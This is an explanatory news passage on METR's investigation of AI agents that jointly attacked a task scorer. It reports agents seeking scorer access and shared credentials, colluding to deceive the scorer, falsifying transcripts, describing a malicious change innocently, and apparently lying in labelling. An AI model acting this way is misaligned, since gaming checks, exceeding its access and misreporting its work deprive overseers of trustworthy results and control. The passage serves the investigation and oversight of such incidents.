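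METR based this explanation on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. It had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
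| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several motives. The AI system labeled the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and as finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want the records to learn about the scorer.

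In experiments with planted hints, models often left the real cause of an answer out of their reasoning, so these motives may be incomplete. They are still worth taking seriously because the agents wrote openly about breaking the rules and, although they tried hard to disguise the record of their actions, made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Most of the agents' messages to one another before the attack were about ways to deceive the scorer, which also fits the explanation.

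The labelling is the weakest part of the evidence. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to label the transcripts, and didn't have time to check the labels carefully. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although the falsifications METR found were small and obvious.

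METR also couldn't run the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident. METR therefore couldn't repeat the test with half the agents told that nobody would read the record of their actions, to see whether fewer of them joined an attack. Without such an experiment, the figure of 97 out of 100 measures how often a motive appeared in the agents' reasoning, but not how many agents would have stayed out of the attack without that motive.

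The same transcripts provided much weaker evidence that a behavior was absent. METR searched them for signs that agents were trying to deceive people rather than automated checks, and found only a few mild cases. In one, an agent gave a malicious software change an innocent-sounding description. METR says its searches could have missed more serious examples, especially if there were only a few.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR did not examine how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards. Someone deciding whether to release the next model would need these answers more than an account of what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and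 collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that American investigators have after a plane crash.

Reading an agent's reasoning may also become less informative, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning text of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. For the worst incidents, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.
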